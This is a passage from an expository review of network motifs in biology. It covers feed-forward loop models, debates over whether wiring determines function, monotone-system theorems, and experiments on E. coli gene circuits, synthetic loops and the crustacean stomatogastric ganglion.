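On the random networks without planted motifs, the method selected the true model every time and reported no spurious motifs. It could also find motifs that Bénichou and colleagues had planted in artificial networks, more easily when the motif was dense and occurred many times. It found motifs in some real nervous systems and none in others.

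This is a real improvement, but the program can choose only among the null models it has. None of the four includes physical distance or a division of the nodes into types, both of which Bénichou and colleagues name as important extensions. None of them describes a network like Artzy-Randrup's grid, so motifs might well be the shortest way to describe its local clusters. The search is also greedy, taking the best next step without looking ahead, and gives no measure of how uncertain the chosen set of motifs is. Because contracted copies cannot overlap, 150 pairs of regulators with shared targets could not become 997 separate supernodes, and the number of copies the program reports is not comparable with an ordinary count.

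Exponential random graph models also model the network as a whole, making its probability depend on how many copies of chosen patterns it contains. They suit a handful of patterns selected beforehand, but Bénichou and colleagues note that they tend to be unstable for patterns in general, and that researchers know of only certain combinations of patterns for which the fitting works reliably. Another family of methods treats the whole network as a collection of overlapping subgraphs and looks for the most economical collection. Holding degrees and reciprocity fixed is harder with these methods because both depend on which subgraphs are in the collection. Fodor and colleagues propose a more modest change, called anchored motifs. They split a pattern's count according to which node of the network sits at a chosen position in the pattern. For three-node patterns and a simple null model, they know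 the distribution of each of these smaller counts, so they can calculate p-values without assuming a bell curve.

A sound result from any of these methods supports only a claim about how frequent a subgraph is relative to the random networks or competing descriptions used for comparison. Bénichou and colleagues state that finding regular features does not establish their function or origin, which they leave to models and experiments. Their method helps researchers choose experiments because it identifies the nodes in each copy of a subgraph.

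## Mathematical models of single motifs

Mathematical models can test the claim that a motif has a characteristic behaviour, and most models of gene circuits start from a single gene. Suppose a cell makes a protein Y at a constant rate β and loses it in proportion to the amount present, partly because enzymes break it down and partly because the cell grows and dilutes it:

dY/dt = β − αY

Here α is the loss rate per minute. The level stops changing when production equals loss, at Yst = β/α. If production starts when the cell has no Y, then Y(t) = Yst(1 − e^(−αt)). If production later stops, Y(t) = Yst e^(−αt), which halves every (ln 2)/α minutes. When the gene simply switches on, Y therefore takes one half-life to reach half its final level. Raising β does not shorten this time, because it raises the final level by the same factor, but a feed-forward loop can change the timing.

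### Eight loops and two kinds of timing

In *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, Mangan and Alon (2003) worked out how each of the eight signed loops responds when X's signal appears or disappears.

| X to Y | Y to Z | X to Z | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Coherent (type 1) |
| − | + | − | Coherent |
| + | − | − | Coherent |
| − | − | + | Coherent |
| + | − | + | Incoherent (type 1) |
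| − | − | − | Incoherent (type 2) |
| + | + | − | Incoherent |
| − | + | + | Incoherent |

In mathematical models of the feed-forward loop, the four coherent types delay the response to a change in one direction, for example from off to on, but not in the other. This effect is called a sign-sensitive delay. The four incoherent types are sign-sensitive accelerators, which speed up the response in one direction only.

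Some loops also respond to only one of their two inputs. Y usually needs a signal of its own, as AraC needs arabinose. Consider the coherent loop in which X represses Y, Y represses Z and X activates Z, in a cell that makes Z only when X is active and Y is not. When X is active, it shuts off Y completely, so the cell makes Z. When X is inactive, the cell makes no Z. In both cases, Y's signal has no effect on the steady level of Z. Mangan and Alon report that some of the rarer types have this defect, and suggest that it may partly explain why selection has worked against them.

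### The delay in a coherent loop

The *araBAD* loop has an AND gate, so Z requires both X (Crp) and Y (AraC). With an OR gate, either X or Y alone could activate Z.

Suppose X becomes active at time zero and the cell contains no Y. X is ready to act on Z immediately, but Y has to accumulate. Let K be the level of Y at which the gene for Z switches on, and T the time Y takes to reach it. Then

K = Yst(1 − e^(−αT))

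and solving for T gives

T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Yst)]

where α is Y's loss rate and Yst the level at which Y would settle. When X becomes inactive, the AND gate closes immediately, however much Y is left. The delay therefore affects switching on but not switching off.

With an OR gate, Z switches on immediately because X is enough. When X becomes inactive, Y falls from Yst and keeps Z on until it drops below K, which takes (1/α) ln(Yst/K). The wiring and signs are unchanged, but the delay now affects switching off. If Y has a half-life of 30 minutes, α is 0.023 per minute and the delays are:

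| K/Yst | AND gate: delay in switching on | OR gate: delay in switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 0.9 | 100 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

An AND loop filters out signals shorter than T, but Y left over from earlier signals can shorten this delay. If Y starts at a level Y0 below K, the delay becomes (1/α) ln[(Yst − Y0)/(Yst − K)]. Suppose K/Yst is 0.3 and the delay is 15 minutes when Y starts at zero. A single ten-minute signal then has no effect on Z. If a second ten-minute signal starts ten minutes after the first ends, the remaining Y cuts the delay to about eight minutes, and the cell starts making Z.

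The delay can also be fragile. If K is 90% of Yst, a 10% fall in β brings the steady level of Y down to K, so Y never crosses the threshold and Z never switches on. The model therefore predicts a delay for a range of parameters, and its length depends on quantities that wiring diagrams don't include. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested the prediction in living bacteria (*The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*).

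### A pulse or a faster rise

In the type 1 incoherent loop, X activates both Z and Y, which represses Z. The cell begins making Z at the full rate, then makes it more slowly once Y reaches the threshold K. Let F be the factor by which Y reduces the production of Z, and suppose Y and Z have the same loss rate α. If Z would settle at level M without repression, it settles at M/F with repression.

When repression begins, at time T, Z has reached M(1 − e^(−αT)), which equals M × K/Yst. Z has then overshot its final level if K/Yst is greater than 1/F, or in other words if F is greater than Yst/K. Strong repression therefore gives a pulse, and weak repression gives only a faster rise. As long as Z reaches half its final level before repression begins, the time it takes is

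(1/α) ln[2F/(2F − 1)]

For half-lives of 30 minutes and K/Yst = 0.5, repression begins after 30 minutes, and the results are:

| F | Final level | Time to half the final level | Time to settle within 10% of it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repression) | M | 30 minutes | 100 minutes | Ordinary rise |
| 1.5 | 0.67 M | 17.5 minutes | 70 minutes | Faster rise |
| 2 | 0.5 M | 12.5 minutes | 26 minutes | Fast rise, then level |
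| 10 | 0.1 M | 2.2 minutes | 190 minutes | Pulse to five times the final level |

A simply regulated gene takes 30 minutes to reach half its final level, whatever that level is, so all three loops with repression are faster by that measure. But the loop with the strongest repression takes almost twice as long as a simple gene to settle, because dilution and degradation remove the surplus Z slowly. When X becomes inactive, production of Z stops immediately and Z decays at its usual rate, so the loops do not speed up the decline.

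Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006), in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, reported faster switching in *E. coli*. The same loop can also respond non-monotonically to graded input, as the title of *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* (2008) indicates. If a low level of X activates Z but produces too little Y to repress it, and a high level of X produces enough, the steady level of Z is highest at an intermediate input. So the same signed loop could produce a pulse, a fast rise or a peak response at intermediate input, depending on its edge strengths.

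### How much the wiring leaves open

The strongest-sounding objection comes from Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*. They modelled the bi-fan, in which X and Y both regulate Z and W, with about 30 differential equations covering the binding of proteins to DNA and the production of RNA and protein. Four of their five variants had signs found in yeast, and they added the fifth for comparison:

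- **A and D.** Z and W each have one activator and one repressor.
- **B.** One output has an activator and a repressor. The other has two inputs of the same sign.
- **C.** All four interactions are activating, and the outputs need both inputs.
- **C′.** All four interactions are activating, but one input is enough.

A bi-fan has been called coherent if every interaction is activating. The usual definition for feed-forward loops, that the direct and indirect paths have the same overall sign, doesn't apply because a bi-fan has only one path from each source to each target.

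Every simulation began with no protein. Some runs had steady inputs, with one input high and the other high, low or off. In others, each input came on for an hour, either together or one after the other, in either order. Under steady inputs, variant A passed its two inputs through as its two outputs, C acted as an AND gate and C′ as an OR gate. Under pulsed inputs, the circuits varied in how much protein they made, how steeply it rose and when it peaked. Ingram and colleagues conclude that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour, and that predicting what a particular bi-fan does requires rate constants or measurements over time.

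This refutes the idea that an unsigned bi-fan has one function. But C and C′ differ in their gates, and the other variants differ in their signs, so the result is weaker evidence against assigning a function to a bi-fan whose signs and gates are both specified. Consider a simplified model in which every gene is either on or off. If each input can activate or repress each output, and each output can have an AND or an OR gate, there are eight possible rules for Z and eight for W, which gives 64 circuits. Specifying the signs leaves four, and specifying the gates as well leaves one. The remaining differences are mostly in timing and strength. Mangan and Alon also specified signs and gates, so the two papers disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest.

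Wall, Dunlop and Hlavacek (2005), in *Multiple Functions of a Feed-Forward-Loop Gene Circuit*, raise an objection that holds even when the sign of each interaction is specified. They studied the type 2 incoherent loop, in which all three interactions are repressive. In *E. coli* they found two such loops in which X and Y respond to the same signal. Galactose, for example, acts on both GalR and GalS, which repress genes for using galactose. At each of the three edges, a signal can independently enable the repressor, block it or have no effect, so this one signed loop has 27 subclasses. Three of these are trivial and symmetry halves the other 24, so Wall and colleagues analysed 12. They modelled repression with Hill functions, which are smooth S-shaped curves rather than sharp thresholds, and tried 681,472 combinations of parameters.

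Across low, intermediate and high signals, the circuits produced 13 different patterns of steady output, and some subclasses could produce six of them. Mangan and Alon had analysed the version in which the signal enables X to repress both Y and Z, and concluded that the signal would lower Z. For this version, Wall and colleagues found that the signal lowered Z in 37% of their circuits, raised it in 13% and had no effect on it in 50%. The signal raises Z when X's repression of Y, which frees Z from repression by Y, outweighs X's direct repression of Z.

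The predicted acceleration was better supported. When the signal disappeared and Z rose, the loop's rise time was shorter than, or similar to, that of a gene with a single repressor. But many loops overshot, and where Y could repress Z at low concentrations, 42% of the circuits took significantly longer to settle than the simple gene, while only 12% took significantly less time. Wall and colleagues also found that the loop switched off faster than the simple gene for some parameters, contrary to Mangan and Alon's claim that the two always switch off at the same speed.

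Those percentages describe the parameters that Wall and colleagues sampled, and cells need not be spread evenly across that range. Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* that a theorist can vary any constant freely, but a cell often controls a circuit through small molecules that switch transcription factors between active and inactive forms. In their example of a gene that activates itself, this can change the effective strength of binding to DNA by only about a thousandfold. The gene has two stable expression levels in part of the theoretical range, and whether the cell can reach that part depends on how tightly the transcription factor binds. Yang and colleagues report that modelling the binding explicitly sometimes gives quite different results from using Hill functions with hand-tuned constants.

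In *Specialized or flexible feed-forward loop motifs* (2009), Macía, Widder and Solé wrote that researchers had repeatedly questioned whether topology and dynamics match one to one. They developed a geometrical method to work out how probable each response is for a given loop. Asking this seems more sensible than asking which single function a loop has.

*Analysis of Structure and Dynamics in Three-Neuron Motifs* (Krauss, Zankl and colleagues, 2019) measured how closely structure and dynamics are related in circuits of model neurons. It covered all 3,411 distinct three-neuron circuits with connections of −1, 0 or +1, including self-connections. Each neuron is on or off and switches at random with probabilities that depend on its inputs. The structural distance between two circuits is the smallest number of connections that differ under any relabelling of the neurons. The dynamical distance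 compares the circuits' probabilities of moving from each of the eight possible states to each of the others.

The two distances had a correlation of 0.59, so structural distance accounts for about a third of the variance in dynamical distance. Changing a single connection could have a small or a large effect. The ratio of excitatory to inhibitory connections mattered much more than structural distance, while the density of connections mattered little. A motif search that ignores signs would therefore leave out the most informative variable in this model. However, the result comes from unrealistic neurons that fire half the time without input.

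### Defining function by the state space

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, accept that a motif's wiring does not strongly determine which gene expression patterns the motif can produce. They argue that wiring does determine more general properties, and they use those properties to define function.

In their model, each of three genes is on or off, and all three update at once according to fixed rules. There are eight possible states, and each leads to exactly one next state. Any starting point must eventually lead to a state that repeats forever or to a cycle of states. The set of states that end up at the same place is a basin. If basin i contains a share s_i of the eight states, the basin entropy is

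S = −Σ s_i ln s_i

It is zero if there is only one basin and largest if every state is its own basin. Ahnert and Fink also count the different cycle lengths that a motif can produce under all possible rules, treating a fixed state as a cycle of length one.

They applied both measures to all 104 distinct wirings of three genes, including those with self-regulation. All 128 possible sets of rules for a feed-forward loop give a single basin that ends in a fixed state, so the loop's average basin entropy is 0 and its only cycle length is 1. A three-node cycle has 64 sets of rules, an average entropy of 0.364 and four possible cycle lengths (1, 2, 3 and 6). More generally, for a given number of edges, motifs with a feed-forward loop and no three-node cycle had relatively few cycle lengths and low entropy.

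This is a real effect of wiring, but for the feed-forward loop it follows from the lack of feedback. X has no inputs, so it takes a fixed value after one step. Y depends only on X, so it becomes fixed one step later, and Z becomes fixed one step after that. The same argument applies to any acyclic circuit, whatever its gates or signs. The measure therefore gives the same score to AND and OR loops, and to loops that pulse and loops that do not. The dispute about function concerned these differences, so Ahnert and Fink's result addresses a different question and does not refute the earlier objections.

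Ahnert and Fink also compared their measures with the enrichment of the 13 three-node patterns in four networks from the superfamily that includes the nervous system of *C. elegans*. They listed the patterns in a fixed order and correlated the changes in each measure with the changes in enrichment from one pattern to the next. The correlation was −0.79 for basin entropy and −0.82 for the number of cycle lengths, so patterns with more complicated dynamics tended to be less enriched. They suggest that real networks may avoid feedback loops because these loops fragment the state space.

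Their p-values, on the order of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹², seem to treat the 48 changes (12 from each network) as independent. But the four profiles were already similar, and the 13 scores in each have only seven degrees of freedom. The p-values therefore overstate the evidence. A correlation of this kind also cannot show that selection caused the pattern.

### Responses that wiring can rule out

Although wiring does not specify what a circuit does, it can sometimes prove what a circuit cannot do. The relevant theory concerns monotone systems, in which a higher input or a higher starting state never leads to a lower state later, once the researcher has chosen which direction counts as "higher" for each variable. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, reviews the theory. For a circuit with one input and one node as its output, the hypotheses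 are:

- Ordinary differential equations describe the circuit, without random noise.
- Each influence has a constant sign. If one node activates another, it never represses it in some other state of the system, and the same holds for the input.
- The graph is balanced, meaning that every loop contains an even number of negative edges when the directions of the arrows are ignored.
- The circuit starts at a steady state.
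- The input never decreases.

Under these conditions the output cannot rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The proof uses the fact that the nodes of a balanced graph split into two groups, with positive edges inside each group and negative edges between them. Reversing the sign of every variable in one group makes all the influences positive. When the input rises from its resting value, the state after any time h is at least as high as it was at the start. The run from time h onward therefore has a starting state and an input at least as high as those of the original run, so it stays at or above that run. This means the state at time t + h is never below the state at time t, so each variable can move in only one direction.

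Only nodes on a path from the input to the output matter, because nodes that the input cannot reach stay at their resting levels and nodes with no path to the output cannot affect it. If every route from input to output through the remaining nodes had the same sign, all routes to any one node would also share a sign, and labelling the nodes with those signs would make the graph balanced. So if a rising input produces a pulse from rest, there must be two routes of opposite sign, either because there is an incoherent feed-forward path or because one route goes around a negative feedback loop. A protein's own decay does not count as negative feedback here, because the theorem restricts only the effects of one variable on another.

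A coherent feed-forward loop can therefore delay its output but cannot produce a pulse when its input steps up from rest. This holds for AND and OR gates and for any rate constants, so it is a stronger result than the simulations can give.

The hypotheses are necessary, however. In a chain where the first protein only decays and the second responds to it, dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ starts at 1 and x₂ at 0, then x₂ = t e^(−t), which rises and falls although there is no negative edge between them. The pulse is possible because the circuit did not start at rest. A protein that activates a gene at low concentrations and represses it at high ones would break the constant-sign condition and could produce a pulse through a single edge.

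A loop with an incoherent path can produce a pulse, but it does not always do so, as the loop with F = 1.5 shows. In an example from Sontag, even the direction of the response depends on the rate constants. One node raises two others at the same rate, and a fourth node grows at a rate of k₃ times one of these minus k₂ times the other. Raising the first node raises the fourth if k₃ is greater than k₂ and lowers it if k₃ is smaller. If the first node instead lowers the node that represses the fourth, raising the first node raises the fourth through both paths, for any positive constants.

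The theorem requires a graph that includes every relevant influence, and a map of gene regulation may not. Wall and colleagues found pulses in circuits that behave like a simple cascade from X to Y to Z, contrary to what Mangan and Alon had assumed about cascades. This is consistent with the theorem, because the signal acts in two places in those circuits. It enables Y to repress Z, which lowers Z quickly, and it enables X to repress Y, which slowly raises Z again. The two routes from the signal to Z therefore have opposite signs, but a graph of genes alone would omit the signal.

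Whole gene networks are rarely balanced, although they can come close. Sontag reports that deleting 41 edges balances a yeast gene network with 690 nodes and 1,082 edges. Random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and of positive and negative edges require about 137 deletions, but they do not preserve degrees, so the comparison does not control for hubs. In a better control, he kept the yeast wiring and swapped the signs of 50 positive and 50 negative edges, and the network then needed about 88 deletions. The arrangement of signs therefore matters as well as the wiring. Even so, 41 edges can create many routes of opposite sign, so a researcher still has to check the particular input and output before ruling anything out.

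### Motifs inside larger networks

The models of gene loops above all treat a circuit in isolation. In a real network, a loop shares its nodes with other loops, and Gorochowski and colleagues found that feed-forward loops connect in markedly different ways in different kinds of network.

*Emergence of dynamic properties in network hypermotifs* (Adler and Medzhitov, 2022) defines a hypermotif as an arrangement of joined motifs. Two feed-forward loops can share one node in six ways, since the node can be X, Y or Z in each loop and the order of the loops does not matter. They can share two nodes, and therefore an edge, in another six ways. Edges can also connect loops that share no nodes, which allows many more combinations.

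Joining motifs can change what they do. In one simulation, Adler and Medzhitov took a type 1 incoherent loop and let Y activate its own production. When X started high, Z rose and fell, as it does in the ordinary loop. When X started low, Y died out and stopped repressing Z, which then rose to a high steady level after a delay. This happened only when Y, rather than X or Z, activated itself. In *E. coli*, self-regulation tends to occur at the Y position, and Adler and Medzhitov suggest that it may make the target genes sensitive to the level of the signal. That explanation requires the self-regulation to be positive, because a negative self-loop would speed up the response but would not create a second stable state.

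Adler and Medzhitov also joined two copies of a two-node oscillator in three different ways without changing the parameters, and the combined circuits settled into different states. So a list of the motifs in a network is not enough to predict its behaviour, even if each motif is fully understood on its own. They chose parameters for which each separate circuit shows its typical behaviour, and they note that other parameters or gates may give other results. Their simulations show that joining motifs can change the response, but not how often this happens in cells.

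A motif's internal wiring can still matter when the motif is part of a larger network. In *Stochastic dynamics and synchronization in motif-based neuronal networks*, Jagdev, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 noisy spiking neurons. Ninety stood alone, and the rest formed 150 reciprocal pairs, 50 feed-forward loops, 100 feed-forward loops with one extra reverse edge, and 40 bi-parallels. All synapses were excitatory, with strong ones within each motif and weaker, random ones between motifs.

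Jagdev and colleagues scored how regular the spiking was relative to the noise. The score peaked at about 1,800 in the motif network and about 800 in a random network with the same average number and strength of inputs. But every synapse in the random network had the same strength, so the comparison does not separate the effect of motifs from that of having some strong synapses. The motif network also fired more often, which may account for some of the difference. The score is averaged over individual neurons and does not directly compare when different neurons fire.

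Two other comparisons are more informative. In the first, Jagdev and colleagues rewired one class of motif at a time without changing the number or strength of its local synapses. Rewiring the reciprocal pairs, or the loops with a reverse edge from Y to X, caused some of the largest falls in the score. In the second, loops with an edge from Y back to X had consistently high scores, while those with an edge from Z back to Y scored close to or below the network average. Both types have three neurons and four synapses of the same strength, so their different scores must come from how the synapses are arranged. This is good evidence that wiring affects behaviour in the simulated network. However, Jagdev and colleagues chose the proportions of the motifs themselves, and the result does not establish that any animal's neurons use them in this way.

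## Experiments on living circuits

Testing a predicted delay or acceleration in a living cell requires following gene expression closely after a sudden change of signal. Alon's group did this in *E. coli* with reporter plasmids, which are small rings of extra DNA. On each plasmid, the promoter under study (the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on) drives the gene for green fluorescent protein. Dividing a culture's brightness by its density gives a measure of how much protein the promoter has produced per cell. The cell's own genes stay in place, and its own transcription factors act on the extra promoter.

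### A delay in the arabinose system

In 2003 Mangan and colleagues tested the sign-sensitive delay in the *araBAD* loop, with Crp as X and AraC as Y. They exposed the bacteria to sudden steps of cAMP, the small molecule that activates Crp when glucose is scarce. Arabinose was present in excess, so AraC became active as soon as the cells made it and only had to accumulate.

*Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs* (Domedel-Puig, Pournara and Wernisch, 2010) describes the comparison circuit, the lactose gene *lacZ*. This gene also needs two conditions, active Crp and the absence of the repressor LacI. Crp does not control LacI, and the chemical IPTG can keep LacI inactive throughout. So both promoters act as AND gates with Crp as one input, but the second input depends on Crp only in the arabinose system.

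The arabinose promoter responded late when the signal appeared and promptly when it disappeared, as the model predicts for an AND gate. A late response could also mean that cAMP enters the cell slowly, that Crp takes time to become active, or that new fluorescent protein takes minutes to become fluorescent. These would delay *lacZ* too, so the control excludes them. It doesn't exclude the possibility that *araBAD* needs more active Crp than *lacZ* does, which would make it respond later to a gradual rise in Crp activity even if AraC were already plentiful. A more direct test would supply AraC from a promoter that doesn't depend on Crp, which should abolish the delay.

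Domedel-Puig and colleagues fitted competing equations to 60 measurements from this experiment, 30 after each kind of step. They compared the models by their evidence, which is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the plausible values of its constants. The evidence for the coherent loop with an AND gate was about 20 billion times that for the lactose-type control. That figure assumes independent measurement errors, which is optimistic for successive readings of a culture, but the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure. The choice of gate is less certain, because the evidence for the AND gate was only 15 times that for the OR gate, and the OR gate did better on two other standard criteria.

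The fluorescence is also an average over many cells. *Single Cell Kinetics of Phenotypic Switching in the Arabinose Utilization System* describes all-or-nothing switching of the arabinose and lactose genes in individual cells. A slow rise in the average could therefore mean that each cell responds slowly, or that the cells switch on at different times. Excess arabinose should make the population less likely to stay split between on and off cells, but it does not rule out differences in timing.

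The same group tested an OR-type loop in the genes for the flagella, the rotating filaments with which *E. coli* swims. The master regulator FlhDC activates the gene for a second regulator, FliA, and either protein can activate the operon *fliL*. The loop should keep *fliL* active for a while after FlhDC disappears. The comparison strain lacked the *fliA* gene, so the experiment intervened directly on Y. It showed the predicted delay, but the usual equations describe the data poorly. After FlhDC disappeared, the *fliL* signal at first increased, whereas the simple loop would at most have kept it constant. When Domedel-Puig and colleagues compared models, a model with no loop had the strongest evidence, ahead even of loops with an explicit time delay, although one of the delayed loops scored narrowly best on another criterion. They suspect that the circuit has further components. Deleting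 *fliA* can show that FliA affects the timing, but not that three genes and an OR gate fully explain it.

### Faster switching in the galactose system

The galactose system contains a type 1 incoherent loop. Crp activates *galE*, shorthand for an operon that encodes enzymes for using galactose. Crp also activates *galS*, whose protein represses *galE*. In their 2006 experiment, Mangan and colleagues grew bacteria on a little glucose and plenty of mannose, another sugar. When the glucose ran out, the cells kept growing on mannose without a pause, but Crp became active. The researchers measured fluorescence about every three minutes.

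Without any inducer, *galE* overshot its final level and then settled. These are the times that each promoter took to reach half its final level:

| Promoter and condition | Active repression | Time in cell generations |
|---|---|---|
| *galE*, no inducer | Yes | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| *galE* with D-fucose | Mostly removed | More than 1 |
| *galE* with the main repressor site deleted | Mostly removed | About 1 |
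| *lacZ* with IPTG | Removed | More than 1 |

A generation lasted between 45 and 90 minutes, depending on the strain and the medium. The cells cannot digest D-fucose, but it resembles galactose closely enough to release the repressor from the DNA. Mangan and colleagues also tried a range of lower doses, and the response changed gradually from an overshoot to a steady rise as the dose increased. The range of doses provides better evidence than a single control would, because it weakens one interaction by degrees in otherwise identical cells.

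Repression is absent or greatly reduced in all three controls, so they show that the acceleration needs repression, but not that Crp has to control the repressor. A second repressor, GalR, binds the same site on *galE*, and the cell seems to make it at a constant rate. Deleting *galS* raised the steady activity of *galE* about 2.6-fold, while deleting *galR* raised it 6.5-fold. D-fucose and deleting the site both interfere with both repressors. A strain in which a constant promoter drives *galS* would test whether Crp's control matters, because it would keep the repression and cut only the edge from Crp to *galS*. Mangan and colleagues discuss this design only as a theoretical alternative.

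GalS is still the best explanation, since a repressor at a constant level lowers production from the start and should not cause an overshoot. Domedel-Puig and colleagues included a constant repressor in their control model, and their analysis favored the incoherent loop over this control by a factor of about 4,000. But they had only 15 measurements, all taken after the system switched on. When they simulated data from an incoherent loop under the same conditions, the analysis favored the correct model over a coherent OR loop by a factor of only 1.3.

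The figure of 0.34 generations also calls for some caution, because it measures progress from a baseline to a final level, and the two levels are close together. In arbitrary units, the steady activity of *galE* was 0.4 when glucose was plentiful and 0.5 on mannose alone, with errors of about 0.1. With D-fucose it reached 4.7. The overshoot also appears in the raw fluorescence, so it is better supported than the exact response time.

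Mangan and colleagues emphasize that the loop behaved as predicted despite the many other interactions around it. But several of those interactions depend on galactose, which the enzymes break down and which increases its own import. The medium contained no galactose, so these feedbacks probably had little effect. The loop was not isolated, because GalR and the repression of *galS* by its own protein were still active, but the experiment was a less demanding test than the full wiring diagram suggests.

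*The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* reports that galactose promoters in living cells also show the loop's non-monotonic response. Neither experiment shows which behaviour, if either, selection favoured.

### A loop that compensates for its own copy number

Engineers can avoid some of the uncertainty about a natural circuit by building the loop themselves. Such a loop can keep a gene's output constant across cells that carry different numbers of copies of the gene. In *Synthetic incoherent feedforward circuits show adaptation*, Bleris, Xie and colleagues (2011) put a target gene and its repressor on the same piece of DNA in mammalian cells. The input X is the number of copies of this DNA, and increasing it raises production of both the target and the repressor.

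A simplified model shows how this can work. With D copies, the cell makes the target's messenger RNA at a rate aD. Each molecule of that RNA is lost at a basic rate d, plus a rate kD due to the repressor. The steady level is

m = aD/(d + kD)

For small D, m rises in proportion to D, and for large D it levels off at a/k. The leveling off depends on how strongly the repressor's effect increases with its amount. If the extra loss rose with D² instead, m would peak and then fall, and if the extra loss reached a maximum, m would keep rising.

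Bleris and colleagues reported that all their incoherent loops adapted to the amount of DNA. In *Suppressing variation in synthetic circuits*, Batchelor and Lahav (2011) describe the comparison circuit, in which the gene regulated itself and its output stayed roughly proportional to copy number. Delivering DNA to a cell population produces a wide range of copy numbers, so a single experiment could cover many of them. Mutations that weakened the repression also weakened the compensation, as Bleris's group had predicted from its model. The most stable loops acted on RNA after transcription.

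More recent work measured how much the details matter. Du, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *miRNA modules for precise, tunable control of gene expression*, used a microRNA, a short RNA that leads to the destruction of messenger RNAs with a matching site. They placed a green target gene and the microRNA on the same DNA, along with a red reporter that showed how much of this DNA each cell had received. Human cells expressed the circuit for 48 hours, and the comparison circuit had no site for the microRNA. They found:

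- One perfectly matching site of 21 nucleotides cut expression by a factor of 10 to 100, but the output still varied with the number of copies.
- One site of 17 nucleotides had no effect.
- Four copies of the 17-nucleotide site kept the output within about a fourfold range while the dosage varied about 200-fold.

These circuits all look the same in a signed wiring diagram. The comparison circuit without a site shows that the difference came from the microRNA's action on the target, not the promoter or the way the cells took up DNA. Du and colleagues then interfered with TNRC6, a scaffold protein that helps microRNAs repress their targets. This abolished repression in the circuit with four weak sites but had little effect on the circuit with one perfect site, so the two versions depend on different cellular machinery.

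They also found that two copies of the microRNA lowered the output 2-fold and three copies lowered it 3-fold, while the compensation remained. This matches the simplified model unusually directly, since doubling k halves a/k and tripling k cuts it to a third. But the design did not transfer automatically to other microRNAs. With two of them, four 17-nucleotide sites repressed strongly, much as a perfect site does, and the group had to switch to sites of eight or nine nucleotides. Of nine circuits that eventually compensated to some extent, five did so over at least a 30-fold range. Since changing one RNA sequence can mean retuning the loop, biologists can hardly infer compensation between natural genes from the wiring pattern alone.

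Batchelor and Lahav suggest that natural incoherent loops may keep gene expression steady while a cell copies its DNA before dividing, but they call this evolutionary advantage speculative. The synthetic loop shows that such a circuit can compensate for copy number, but it cannot show that bacteria or human cells use one for that purpose.

### Behaviour without fitness

The arabinose, galactose and copy-number experiments measured gene expression, not growth or survival. Mangan and colleagues propose that a faster rise of *galE* prepares a starving cell for galactose that may soon appear. An experimenter could test this by growing normal bacteria together with bacteria whose *galS* has a constant promoter, in a culture where glucose runs out and galactose arrives at unpredictable times. If the normal bacteria did not outcompete the others, this explanation would lose support, although the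 acceleration itself would still be real. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the benefit of delays and accelerations for filtering noisy inputs "has been hypothesized".

The galactose experiment therefore supports only part of the causal-role claim. Removing repression changed the timing of expression in living cells, so repression has a causal role in that timing, but it is still unknown whether the cell's use of galactose depends on the faster response. The evidence for a causal role is somewhat weaker for the arabinose loop, because it was compared with a different operon rather than with the same loop with one edge removed. Both experiments give good support to the claim about behaviour under the conditions tested.

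These experiments give much less support to claims about other loops. The 2006 paper reports 138 feed-forward loops in *E. coli*, but the experiments cover three systems (arabinose, galactose and flagella), which were already well known and were not a random sample of the 138. Wall and colleagues found that loops also differ in which signals reach their regulators. Nor can the tested loops explain why some types are common. Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026), in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, acknowledge that demonstrations of how particular loops behave "do not by themselves explain the relative frequencies of all eight types", and that non-adaptive evolution may contribute.

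### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

A neural circuit can change its behaviour within minutes while its wiring stays the same, a difficulty that the bacterial experiments mostly avoided by holding conditions steady. The best-known case is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles. It can keep producing rhythms in a dish, and physiologists have worked out its connections by recording from identified pairs of cells.

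One of these rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about once a second. A pacemaker group fires first, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY. The pacemaker group inhibits both LP and PY, and LP inhibits PY, so the circuit contains a feed-forward loop as a partial subgraph. Because all three connections are inhibitory, it would count as a type 2 incoherent loop. But LP also inhibits the pacemaker group, PY inhibits LP, and the pacemaker neurons generate bursts of their own. The standard prediction for this loop describes how it responds when a signal switches on or off, so it is of little use for a circuit that is continuously active.

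Neuromodulators, substances that alter the strength of existing synapses and the electrical properties of neurons, can make the ganglion produce different rhythms. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine each evoke a distinct version of the pyloric rhythm, differing in speed, timing and which neurons take part. Some neurons can even switch from one rhythm to another. Each ganglion is compared with itself without the added substance, so anatomical differences between animals cannot explain the result. A graph that records only which neurons connect would be the same in all these states.

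Conversely, circuits with different parameters can produce similar activity, at least in simulation. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit, varying synapse strengths and neuron properties. Some versions produced almost indistinguishable rhythms even though these values differed widely. This partly supports reasoning from wiring, because a circuit may not need finely tuned strengths to work. But many other combinations did not produce the normal rhythm, so the wiring alone did not guarantee it. Circuits with similar rhythms under the one set of conditions simulated could also respond differently to a drug or a change in temperature.

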